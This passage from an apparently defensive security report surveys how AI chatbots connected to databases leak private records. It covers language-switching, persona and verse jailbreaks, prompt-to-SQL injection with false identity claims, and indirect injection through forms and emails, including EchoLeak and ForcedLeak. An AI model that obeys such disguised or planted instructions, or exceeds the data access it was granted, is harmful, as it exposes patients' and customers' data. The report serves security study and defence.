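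Filters can have the same weakness. Wei and colleagues argued that a safety mechanism must be as sophisticated as the model it protects, or attackers will exploit the abilities it lacks. A filter trained mainly on English falls short of that standard when it guards a model that reads dozens of languages. A message that switches language mid-sentence could also make sense to the model without containing a phrase the filter recognizes. In the Base64 tests, the attack was by far the most effective when the researchers encoded both the question and the answer. Similarly, a patient who asks for her reply in another language may get it past an output filter that reads only English. The clinic can't simply block other languages, because some of its patients speak them.

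The most relevant recent tests of data leaks come from government AI safety institutes, which have worked together through an international network. They ran a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and an exercise on agents in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which reviews each institute's role, found no later published exercise.

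The July 2025 exercise did test whether agents leak sensitive information, in nine languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the institutes ran two models as agents and used two others as judges. People then annotated the results and could consult the judges' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, and they describe the models' results as secondary. Results from two mid-2025 models would also be a poor guide to what a clinic might buy now.

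Agents in that exercise had trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, which complicates any claim that a language caused a leak. Singapore's and South Korea's institutes followed this up in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which covers 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. They looked for five kinds of leakage risk, including failing to recognise that a password, for example, is sensitive, and failing to consider whether the reader is inside or outside the company. If an agent leaks a record during an attack in Korean, the tester needs to know how often it leaks the same record in Korean with no attack, and how often in English.

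Singapore's institute also held a public challenge in 2026, in which people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to get AI applications to leak data in English and in regional languages. A summary on the web page for Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports inconsistent security behaviour and "inadequate multilingual protections". The challenge is close to the clinic's situation because the testers were trying to extract data from finished applications. The summary supports the claim that the weakness exists, but it gives no rates to show how large the weakness is.

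### Stories and personas

A model continues text, and a story changes which continuation fits. A refusal fits well when a user asks a polite assistant for something forbidden, but it is out of character for someone described as having no rules and never saying no. The fiction may also make it unclear whether the usual rules apply, since novelists write about crimes.

The best-known early persona prompt was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which ChatGPT users shared widely. Wei and colleagues explain its success in terms of competing objectives. Its dense instructions for playing the character engaged the model's training to follow instructions, and it had the model begin its answer with the character's name, which made a refusal unlikely to follow. Companies have since trained their models to refuse many familiar patterns of impersonation, so DAN's past success doesn't show how well persona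 prompts work now.

Simple fictional framing still sometimes works. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that researchers at the University of Technology Sydney got a commercial model to create a disinformation campaign against an Australian political party by calling the task a simulation.

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate use of fiction in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*. They wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories, each with a harmful procedure embedded in the plot, and asked 26 models to analyse them using Vladimir Propp's method. Propp had found that Russian folktales share a fixed sequence of plot functions, such as the hero receiving guidance or obtaining a magical object. A model that explains in detail what guidance the hero received also explains the harmful procedure, although the user asked only for literary analysis.

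On average the models gave unsafe answers 71.3% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in about a third of cases and Qwen3-Max in 94%. The rate was 95% for stories about manipulating people and 89.7% for cyberattacks, but only 51.5% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Bisconti and colleagues suspect that companies train models harder to refuse requests about these hazards. Even models that refused seldom identified the harmful material in the story, which suggests they were reacting to something odd about the request and hadn't recognised its purpose.

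The 71.3% figure may overstate the attack's success. According to one caption, the breakdown by subject covers the ten best-performing prompts, yet the overall figure given there is the same, so the average may leave out most of the 40 stories. Bisconti and colleagues also compare the result with their earlier work on verse rather than with the same requests in plain prose, so it isn't clear how much the fiction added.

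The result is also hard to apply to a database, because each story already contained at least the beginnings of the harmful procedure, which the model had to extract and elaborate. Patient 20417 can't put her neighbour's medical history into a story, because she doesn't know it. If she asks the booking assistant to play a receptionist reading out Thursday's list, the model can either query the database or make up some patients. Made-up patients work well in a story, so a fictional attack is especially likely to produce convincing leaks that aren't real.

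### Verse

The same laboratory, Icaro Lab in Italy, had first tested jailbreaks written as poems. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments on 25 models from nine companies in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They published the study in November 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They sent each prompt to each model once, with no follow-up messages, no added system prompt and the company's default safety settings.

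For the smaller experiment, Bisconti and colleagues wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian. Each poem wraps a harmful request in metaphor and closes with one explicit instruction. The models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time on average, ranging from 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to zero for GPT-5 nano. Anthropic's three models ranged from 10% to 45%. With only 20 poems, each answer moves a model's score by five points, so GPT-5 at 10% and GPT-5 mini at 5% differ by one poem. Bisconti and colleagues give no rate for the same 20 requests in prose, so this experiment doesn't show how much the verse contributed.

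The larger experiment compared 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by the industry consortium MLCommons, with verse versions of the same requests. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the verse, with five of the handmade poems as style examples and an instruction not to add or improve any harmful content. Across all 25 models, 8.08% of answers to the original requests were unsafe, compared with 43.07% of answers to the verse.

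| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The word "universal" in the title is too strong. Verse made a large difference to models from seven of the nine companies but a small one to OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 the attack success rate fell from 2.27% to 0.60%. The overall rate rose about fivefold, and the abstract's claim that verse raised success "up to 18 times" seems to rest on Qwen3-Max, where the rate rose from 2.93% to 55.44%.

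Smaller GPT-5 models refused more often. The converted poems succeeded 1.47% of the time against nano, 3.73% against mini and 6.14% against the full model. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to understand a request made through metaphor, or may default to refusing when an input looks strange. They haven't tested either idea.

Three models that anyone can download judged the answers: gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of them labelled it unsafe. Five people also labelled 600 of the answers, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between people and judges. But all three judges were also among the 25 models tested, and DeepSeek-R1 had written the converted poems. The rubric counted any compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so some of those answers may have been of little use to a criminal.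 Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that judge models tend to overcount harm, but they think their rates are more likely too low than too high because they judged conservatively. The absolute rates seem less reliable than the gap between prose and verse, since the same judges scored both.

Privacy showed the largest rise of the benchmark's twelve categories of harm, from 8.07% to 52.78%. The experiment measured only the text of the answers. The models had no customers' files, and an answer could count as unsafe by explaining how to intrude on somebody's privacy, so 52.78% is not the chance that a poem will extract a customer's file from a company's database. The handmade poem about covertly extracting data worked on 20 of the 25 models, but it was also a request for a technique. Bisconti and colleagues state that they did not test chatbots with document retrieval, agents, or the additional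 filters that companies use.

### What makes verse work

In December 2025 Federico Pierucci, one of the poetry researchers, was still unsure why the poems worked. He said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that the team was trying to learn whether the verse, the rhyme or the metaphor was mainly responsible. João Queiroz, a Brazilian scholar, thought this a serious gap. In *Versificação Adversarial em Português como Operador de Jailbreak em LLMs* (2026), he objected that the experiments treat "poeticness" as one thing and do not control for metre, rhyme or difficulty of vocabulary. He also criticised the team for using models both to write the poems and to judge the answers, and for keeping the poems secret, which stops outsiders from checking them.

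Sorokoletova and colleagues, from the same laboratory, studied the question in a single model, Qwen3-14B. Verse raised its rate of unsafe answers from 10.44% to 46.92%. They then edited 30 pairs of poems and prose requests one poetic device at a time, removing the device from the poems and adding it to the prose. No device was decisive, and each edit changed the safety verdict in about 16% of cases on average.

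The most useful clue came from making prose requests rhyme, which turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. In all seven cases, the researchers attributed the change to replacing an explicit harmful word with a milder synonym to fit the rhyme. Verdicts also changed when they put the explicit words back into the poems and took them out of the prose, but not when they swapped in moderately neutral words. They conclude that many small irregularities add up, and that much of the effect comes from avoiding words that the model has learned to refuse.

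They also examined the model's attention, a measure of how heavily it draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. A simple classifier using only attention could tell poems from prose almost perfectly, but it was much worse at predicting whether an answer would be unsafe. The model evidently distinguishes poems from prose, but this doesn't help it detect the harmful request. Researchers disagree about how much attention explains a model's output, and 30 pairs on one mid-sized model is a small sample. The finding about vocabulary needs less interpretation because it comes from changing the words and observing the effect.

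Queiroz's essay contains no experiment, although it is sometimes mistaken for a Portuguese replication. He points out that the poetry researchers tested only English and Italian, and asks whether models have weaker guardrails in Portuguese because they were trained on fewer safety examples in it. He proposes systematic tests of metre and rhythm using Brazilian forms such as *cordel*, a tradition of popular verse. He also predicts that experimental prose could work better than poetry because it is harder to spot.

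### Other literary styles

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) extended the laboratory's work to 31 models, most of them newer. It disguises harmful requests in five styles: cyberpunk tales to analyse, bureaucratic language, fragments to interpret, theological disputes and stream-of-consciousness memoirs. In every case, a model automatically rewrote the AILuminate request as a scholarly task whose answer would contain the harmful content. None of the styles is verse, although the Indian Express described the work as tricking 31 systems with poetry.

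The original requests produced unsafe answers 3.84% of the time and the disguised ones about 55%. Of the five disguises, theological dispute worked best, at 64.68%, and stream-of-consciousness memoir worked worst, at 36.83%. The memoir is the closest of the five to the experimental prose Queiroz had in mind, so its result counts mildly against his prediction, though the benchmark doesn't compare it directly with verse.

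Galisai and colleagues told their judges to mark an answer unsafe when unsure. Answers about theology were presumably harder to judge than plain refusals, so the instruction probably widened the gap, but it is unlikely to have created a gap of about fifty points.

Success rates still varied widely between models. In the privacy category, the disguised requests succeeded 10.9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33.3% on GPT-5.4, 78.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.6% on Grok 4.20. Again, no model held any private records.

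A model's resistance to one style is a poor guide to its resistance to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the converted poems, 10% of the handmade poems, about a third of the cyberpunk tales and 25.5% of the disguised requests in the newer benchmark. OpenAI's models gave unsafe answers to between 35% and 57% of the tales, although several of them had almost completely resisted the handmade poems. The requests and judges varied somewhat between these studies, but a vendor that reported only Haiku's 0.6% would badly mislead customers.

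All of this evidence on verse and literary disguise comes from one group of researchers, several of whom work for Dexai, an AI company that Piercosma Bisconti co-founded. Queiroz has called for independent replication.

### Asking for a record in verse

A jailbreak for harmful text elicits something the model can already produce, such as instructions it learned in training. The neighbour's appointment, however, is in the clinic's database, so a poem has to change the query the model writes, and the database has to return the row. Galisai and colleagues argue that a jailbreak may become an unsafe tool call when a model can query databases or send messages. That is plausible, but their benchmark did not let models use tools.

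Disguising a request in verse may also help an attacker less when the chatbot is connected to a database. If verse works largely by avoiding alarming words, it does little for "Show me the appointments of patient 20418", which contains none. Metaphor could even hinder the attacker, because a query for one patient needs an exact number or name, and a model that misreads the metaphor will fetch the wrong row or nothing. A request for every patient's row doesn't need that precision, so it could still work when the wording is vague.

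Changing the form of a request is more useful against the clinic's filters. If a filter looks for phrases such as "all patients" or for questions about other people's records, the patient can translate the phrase, have a fictional character say it or replace it with an image. Pierucci told DW that a text can be rewritten in infinitely many ways, and that some will look less alarming than the original. Training the filter on poems too would therefore leave many other styles to try.

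The Indian Express article quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that Claude's protections have many layers and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". That may not be true of the clinic's system prompt and message filter, since one rewording might defeat both. Access control would give the same result whether the request was written in Zulu, as a play or in couplets.

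## From a persuaded model to a database query

Suppose patient 20417 signs in to the booking assistant, claims to be the on-call doctor, and asks for the medical notes of everyone with an appointment tomorrow. This time the model complies. Her message passes through the same steps as her harmless question about her own appointment, and the clinic could stop the leak at any of them.

1. The website's software adds her message to the context, next to the line stating that the signed-in patient is number 20417. A filter could examine the message, but a real on-call doctor might type the same words. The software also knows that she signed in with a patient's account, so it could have refused her any request meant for staff.
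2. The model writes a query for the names, telephone numbers and notes of everyone with an appointment tomorrow. It leaves out the condition on the patient number. The software could have added that condition itself, using the number from the sign-in.
3. The software checks that the query only reads data, which it does, and passes it on. A stricter check could have rejected any query that wasn't confined to patient 20417.
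4. The database receives the query from the service account, which may read every row, and returns 31 rows. If the database had known which patient was asking and applied her permissions, it would have returned her own row at most.
5. The software adds the 31 rows to the context. It could have looked for patient numbers other than 20417 and stopped there.
6. The model turns the rows into a tidy paragraph about each patient. A filter could scan the answer, but it reads like an ordinary handover note.

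The checks that rely on the number from her sign-in would have held, because nothing she types can change it.

### How much can leak

Her story got the model to write the wrong query, but the service account's permissions determined how much any query could return. If she next asks for every patient, the account will return 40,000 rows. If the clinic had barred the account from the notes column, her story would still have fooled the model, but she would have got only names and telephone numbers, not diagnoses.

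Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, list the shared account among eight weaknesses of agents that analyse databases. They point out that an attacker can simply ask the agent for tables that the attacker's own account cannot open.

Other limits slow an attacker down but don't reduce the total number of records she can retrieve. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and some software cuts off long results, but she can request patient records fifty at a time.

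### Prompt-to-SQL injection

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "prompt-to-SQL injection" for attacks that lead a model to write a harmful database query. *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), the team's expanded study for a software-engineering conference, added a second framework and tests of real applications. *Words Become SQL*, the magazine article described earlier, is the team's version for practitioners.

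Most of the tests used a small job-listings website with a chatbot, built with LangChain and then LlamaIndex. The database had one table of users, with their email addresses and telephone numbers, and another of job postings. The chatbot's database login could read every table and run any SQL statement. The main results come from GPT-3.5, and the conference version of the paper reports 20 runs of each attack.

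The first tests used LangChain's standard prompt, which asked the model to limit the number of rows unless the user specified a number, but didn't restrict whose data a user could request. The chatbot complied in every trial when asked to delete a table, change a record or print the contents of the users table. These attacks needed no jailbreak because no instruction forbade them. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026), summarising this work, notes that an attacker doesn't need to know SQL because a plain-language request is enough.

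The researchers then added restrictions to the prompt, including a rule against any statement that would modify the database. Directly telling the chatbot to ignore this rule failed, but the chatbot deleted the users table after they told it to play a database assistant that could run anything.

The other restriction closely resembled the clinic's rule. The prompt instructed the model that queries should return results only for the user who was asking, and the software inserted that user's authenticated number. This blocked some attacks, but when the user claimed to be user number 2 and asked for that person's email address, the attack succeeded in all 20 trials.

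The model followed the claim even though it contradicted the number the software had supplied. A more strictly worded prompt might have prevented this, but Pedro and colleagues know of no way to write one that is provably safe against every input.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the team had set the model to pick its most likely token almost every time, which made the 20 trials of one message nearly identical. The trials show that the attack is repeatable, but not how many other wordings would work or how many other prompts would fail.

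Attacks that read from a database are harder to block than attacks that write to it. One of the five real applications in the study had code that banned statements that change data. This made the write attacks impossible, but such a ban doesn't protect confidentiality. The query for patient 20417's appointment and the query for her neighbour's differ by one digit, and neither changes the database, so the clinic may never notice the second.

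The team tried the attacks on seven models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and got past the read restriction on all of them. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate and required more elaborate messages. For this comparison, they recorded only whether an attack could succeed, not how often it did.

The researchers installed their own copies of the five real applications, all open-source projects, and hired two security analysts, who had up to three hours with each application. The analysts made unauthorised changes through four of the five, and planted records that altered the chatbot's answers in all five. They couldn't test whether a user could talk the chatbot past a read restriction, because none of the applications' prompts contained one. The study therefore gives no success rate for that attack outside the researchers' own website.

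All these results come from 2023 models, which a company building a chatbot now would be unlikely to choose. The magazine article repeats the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results and includes no tests of newer models. It adds that public reports of customer databases deleted this way remain rare, perhaps because companies disclose little and the technology is new. In it, Pedro and colleagues also warn developers not to rely on a stronger model's resistance, which they call "incidental".

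### Newer models and written rules

Newer models follow access rules in a prompt more often, but they still break them even when nobody is trying to trick them. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) uses three standard collections of database questions, with invented job roles for each of the 53 databases. Each role could read or change only certain columns. The prompt stated the user's role and its permissions, and the model had to write a query, or refuse if the question needed a forbidden column.

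The table gives the violation rate, the share of all questions on which the model either wrote a query when it should have refused or wrote one that exceeded the role's permissions. It lists the collections from easiest to hardest.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
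| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.1% | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Snowflake Arctic R1 7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

The models should have refused about two-thirds of the BIRD questions. The Snowflake model, which specialises in writing SQL, had a violation rate of 65.1%, so it hardly ever refused. GPT-5's rate of 10.5% means that it may have written a query for as many as one in six of the questions it should have refused.

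Fei and Yang counted the queries that models wrote, not the data that anyone received. A database with its own permissions would have rejected the forbidden queries, and Fei and Yang recommend keeping that check. The clinic's database would run such queries. The main tests covered rules about columns, such as a ban on reading medical notes, while the booking assistant's rule is about rows.

A long conversation can weaken a written rule further. Wang and colleagues sent agents a series of innocent requests, then one that the rules forbade. With the same agent software, the attack succeeded in 12% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on GPT-5.2, 28% on Gemini 3 Flash and 44% on DeepSeek V3.2. In tests of two commercial services, it succeeded in 24% of attempts on Google's BigQuery and none on Databricks. Each figure comes from only 25 attempts, and success meant any unauthorised effect, not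 necessarily a leaked record.

They also planted false claims about a user's identity or access in the data the agents read. These claims succeeded in 24 to 56% of attempts on four open-source agents and in none on the two commercial services.

### Learning the layout of the database

An outside attacker doesn't know what tables a database contains, so Pedro and colleagues describe the attack in two stages. The attacker first gets the chatbot to reveal the names of tables and columns, which the model has in its context so that it can write queries. The attacker then uses those names to ask for specific data, rewording the request until it works.

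Sean Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, demonstrated both stages in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*. He built a chatbot on a sample database, with prompts that forbade access to certain tables. A direct request for employee records failed. After learning the name of the employee table, the attacker repeatedly and falsely claimed that all the data contained his own name, and supplied sample answers that referred to restricted tables. The chatbot then returned the records. Park gives no number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it works. Trend Micro sells protection against such attacks.

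A tester for Synack, a security testing company, completed only the first stage. According to Synack's *Hidden Database Access in Your AI Stack*, a client's chatbot had a filter that rejected messages that seemed malicious, and it blocked hours of attempts. The tester then placed a database request after an ordinary question about the client's projects, and the chatbot returned the structure of a table. The tester calls the request natural language, although it contained a short SQL command. The report describes a leak of the table's structure, but not of any customer's records.

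If the clinic's assistant disclosed its column names, that wouldn't directly harm any patient's privacy. But withholding the names from the model isn't much of a defence, because it can guess them. When Fei and Yang removed every forbidden column from the database description they gave the model, GPT-5 mini's violation rate on the BIRD questions rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. In each run of about 1,500 questions, it wrote an average of 144 queries that used real columns it wasn't allowed to read, compared with 69 when it had the full description.

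Hiding the columns did reduce the most damaging queries, those that broke the rules and would have returned the correct answer. They fell from 43 per run to 30 for GPT-5 mini, and from 329 to 54 for a version of DeepSeek V3.2.

### Documents and tools

Many chatbots access company data without writing SQL, and they can still show users more than they are entitled to see. Document retrieval selects text by its similarity to the question, which doesn't depend on what the user has permission to read. Suppose the clinic copies all its files into one searchable store so that the assistant can answer questions about parking and opening hours. A patient who asks whether anyone has complained about Dr Osei may get an answer drawn from a confidential personnel letter.

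On the clinic's file server, only the manager could open that letter. The copy in the store has the same protection only if the developers recorded who may read it and the software checks that record at every search. If it doesn't, a patient can learn what the letter says without a false claim or clever wording, because the software puts the letter into the context and the model answers from it, as designed.

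The clinic could replace text-to-SQL, in which the model writes its own queries, with a tool that takes a patient number and returns that patient's appointments. This is safe only if the tool takes the number from the sign-in, or checks the number the model supplies against the sign-in. Otherwise, patient 20417 could ask about patient 20418, and the model could fill in that number.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes this mistake in a travel-booking agent. Tenable, which sells security products for AI systems, built the agent with a Microsoft service that requires no programming and filled it with invented customers and card details. The designers wanted each customer to see one booking at a time, so they chose a tool that fetches a single item, but nothing restricted whose booking it fetched. When a tester asked for bookings 23 to 25, the agent used the tool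 three times and returned the card details from all three.

The same agent let customers change their travel dates, using a tool that could also change the price. A tester used it to reduce the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. A tool that accepted only dates and guest numbers would have prevented this however the request was worded, though Tenable presents it as a prompt injection. Tenable designed the agent itself, so the test is evidence that developers can easily make these mistakes, but it doesn't measure how many companies have made them.

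### Chatbots with more access than their users

Tenable's testers got the card details with a plain request. Synack's *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot* describes an even more basic problem at one of the company's clients, where the tester Kuldeep Pandya found a login page that accepted any name. According to its own replies, the chatbot behind the page could look up employee data and run SQL queries.

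Pandya asked how many departments the organisation had, and the chatbot ran a query and answered 73. It then ran a query that Pandya had written, and gave its database login as "postgres", which is normally the administrator account in PostgreSQL. Pandya had it list the tables and retrieved ten rows from one about people. The chatbot could also list and read files on the server. Pandya reported the problem.

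The tester didn't have to persuade this chatbot of anything, because it gave a stranger the same access its developers had given it. A model that resisted every jailbreak might have done the same, since the report mentions no rule against it. Pandya's title refers to dumping a database, but the tester took ten rows, enough to demonstrate the vulnerability. Synack benefits from publishing such stories, and it names neither the client nor the model.

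Narrower permissions would have prevented this case, but they can't prevent every leak, because an attacker can combine answers that are harmless separately. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who is allowed to see tax totals but not any individual's tax. The user asks for the total across all regions, then for the total without the northern region, where only one taxpayer lives. Subtracting the second total from the first gives that person's exact tax.

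When the researchers sent agents sequences of permitted queries like this, they reconstructed protected data in 8 to 44% of attempts on the open-source agents, 12% on BigQuery and none on Databricks. When they instead gave the agent one broad task and let it plan the queries, they succeeded in 20 to 40% on the open-source agents, 12% on BigQuery and 4% on Databricks. A clinic that lets staff see totals but not individual records has the same problem, and checking each query separately won't reveal it.

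### Real records and invented ones

A chatbot that appears to have leaked a record may have made it up. LangChain's prompt sets out a question, a query, the query's results and an answer, in that order. Pedro and colleagues explain that LangChain has to stop the model as soon as it reaches the place for the results. Otherwise the model would invent them, even though the database had not run the query.

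A chatbot's description of its own access is also weak evidence. Abbas and Xu got answers about cloud servers from Llama while it was running on a Windows machine. In Pandya's case, the chatbot's description of its abilities was correct, but Pandya treated it as a lead and tested it. Pandya received even the ten rows through the chatbot, so the strongest confirmation would come from the client, who could look them up in the table.

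Testers who control the data can check whether an answer came from the database or was invented by the model. The clinic could add a fictitious patient with an unusual name and telephone number, then attack the assistant from another patient's account. If the answer contains that number, the model is very unlikely to have invented it. If the answer describes a patient who isn't in the database, no record has leaked, even if the details are convincing.

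The software's logs help with the cases in between. They can show which query the model wrote, whether the database ran it and which rows came back. If forbidden rows enter the context but the model leaves them out of its answer, the attacker may still extract them with a later message. An answer may also combine a real patient's name with an invented diagnosis. Only the name is then a leak, although both could harm the patient.

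A forbidden query doesn't always retrieve what the user wanted. When given the full description of the database, GPT-5 mini wrote about 194 queries per run on the BIRD questions that broke Fei and Yang's rules, and only 43 of them would have returned the correct answer. The other 151 could still have been harmful, since a query that returns the wrong rows may still expose someone's data.

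## Instructions hidden in documents and records

If the clinic applied patient 20417's own permissions to every query, nothing she typed would get her another patient's row. An attacker could still reach the records through someone allowed to read them. Suppose the clinic also gives its receptionists a staff assistant that can read every patient's row and send email.

1. On Friday, an outsider fills in the clinic's public booking form. In the "reason for visit" box, below a complaint about his knee, he writes an instruction meant for any AI assistant that reads the form. The website saves the whole text in the appointments table.
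2. On Monday, a receptionist signs in and asks the assistant to summarise the day's appointments.
3. The model writes a suitable query. The database returns the appointments, and the software adds them to the context, including the outsider's text.
4. The model follows the instruction as though it were part of the receptionist's request. It looks up the medical notes of the day's patients, which she may read, and makes a second tool call that emails them to the outsider.
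5. The receptionist sees an ordinary summary.

When patient 20417 attacked the booking assistant directly, she was the user, so the clinic could have stopped her by checking what she was allowed to read. In this indirect injection, the software checks the receptionist's permissions and correctly finds that the receptionist may read the notes, but nothing checks who will receive them.

The outsider has less control than a direct attacker. He can't see the assistant's replies, so he can't reword his message in response, and he has to guess what the receptionist will ask and which tools the assistant has. But he doesn't need an account, and he can submit the form as often as he likes.

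### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data this way:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to send data outside.

The staff assistant has all three, and the clinic could prevent the leak by removing any one of them. If a separate assistant summarised the forms and could read nothing else, it might still follow the outsider's instruction, but it would have no medical notes to send. If the staff assistant read only text that employees had written themselves, it would never see the instruction. If it could not contact anyone outside the clinic, it might still gather the notes, but it could only show them to the receptionist.

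The first two capabilities are often the reason for having an assistant. An inbox supplies both, since it holds private messages and anyone can add to it. The third is easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can request a web address, even to load an image, because the address can include data that whoever runs the site can read. He also counts a link that the user might click.

Data can even leave without a web request. In *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, Willison discusses a 2025 demonstration against Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira. An outsider files a support ticket containing an instruction, and an employee asks an AI tool to handle the ticket. The model uses the employee's access to collect internal data and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The clinic would have the same problem if its staff assistant could add a note to a patient's booking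 confirmation.

A company can also combine the three capabilities without noticing, by connecting tools that are each safe alone but come from different makers. Willison warns that no single vendor can then fix the problem. Sometimes a single tool has all three capabilities. He cites a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that could read public comments, open private projects and publish changes.

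### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use Copilot to steal data by sending an employee one email. In *EchoLeak* (2025), Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack, largely from Aim's account.

The attacker had no access to Copilot. But when the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the attacker's email along with internal material. Instructions in the email led the model to put sensitive details from its context into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software tried to load the image, it sent those details to the attacker's server.

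Aim got past all three of Microsoft's defences. A classifier scanned for injected instructions, so Aim worded the email like an ordinary business request to its human reader. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it missed one way of writing them. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved site, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch other addresses on request and so relayed the data.

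Reddy and Gujral call this attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click anything, though someone did have to ask Copilot a question. Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025 and told Fortune (2025) that the flaw had not affected customers.

Reddy and Gujral also make the doubtful claim that EchoLeak was the first known case of a prompt injection causing actual data theft from a commercial AI product. Rehberger records a February 2024 flaw in the same product, in which a phishing email got Copilot to collect inbox data and hide it in a link. The user had to click that link, so EchoLeak may have been the first case that needed no click. Willison lists 14 other cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from many companies.

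### Later cases

Researchers have since found similar flaws in other products. Noma Security found ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records (The Hacker News, 2025). Capsule Security found another Agentforce flaw, PipeLeak, described in Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes one in ChatGPT, which users can connect to their email and other accounts. Two security firms independently found ways to steal data through Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, and The Hacker News (2026) compares their reports.

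| Flaw and product | Where the text entered | Data within reach | How data left | Fixed | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Employee's email and files | Image address | May 2025 | No evidence, according to Microsoft |
| ForcedLeak, Agentforce | Public enquiry form | Customer and sales records | Image address | By September 2025 | Unknown |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Email or shared file | Connected accounts, past chats, saved memories | Web requests | December 2025 | Unknown |
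| PipeLeak, Agentforce | Public enquiry form | Records of potential customers | Email | By April 2026 | Unknown |
| RovoBlast, Rovo | Link | Jira, Confluence, connected services | Image address | July 2026 | None reported |
| Unnamed flaw, Rovo | Uploaded document | Jira, Confluence, connected services | Web requests | Unconfirmed on 8 August 2026 | None reported |

These reports describe private data leaking from a product, which is closer to the clinic's worry than most jailbreak research is. But they are demonstrations, and they don't show how often an attack would work in ordinary use. Radware claims a 100% success rate for one variant but doesn't say how many times it tried.

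The firms that found these flaws sell security products or services, so they have a reason to make the flaws sound serious. The vendors' fixes are good evidence that most of the flaws were real. The evidence for the unnamed Rovo flaw is weaker, because only its discoverer, PromptArmor, has reported it. PromptArmor says in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* that it told Atlassian about the flaw in May 2026, received a case number and then heard nothing more. It published on 5 August, when the attack still worked.

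PromptArmor calls its attack zero-click too, but The Hacker News objects that the victim has to give Rovo the poisoned document and then ask it to do something. The data is then sent without the victim's approval. The Hacker News adds that both Rovo attacks can reach only data the victim is allowed to read. A receptionist's account would expose less than a manager's, though in a clinic it might still expose every patient's data.

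### Closing one exit at a time

Willison writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases on his list, usually by blocking the route the data took. The model could still follow planted instructions, but attackers could no longer use that route to extract data. In several products, researchers then found another route.

In the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce, data left through an image address. Salesforce already restricted where images could come from, but its list of trusted sites included a domain whose registration had lapsed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the company secured the domain again and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses. These measures don't stop a model from following instructions submitted through a form. About seven months after ForcedLeak was reported, Capsule disclosed PipeLeak, in which the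 instructions again came from a public form but the agent sent the records by email.

Claw Times (2026), a secondary source, reports that Salesforce has since fixed the scenario Capsule described and that its agents now ask for human confirmation by default before acting by email. This confirmation step is another control on data leaving the system, and it depends on an employee noticing that an email is suspicious.

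Claw Times reports that Microsoft's January 2026 patch for a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, did not fully stop data from leaking. Security Boulevard describes the flaw only as patched, so Claw Times's claim needs better confirmation.

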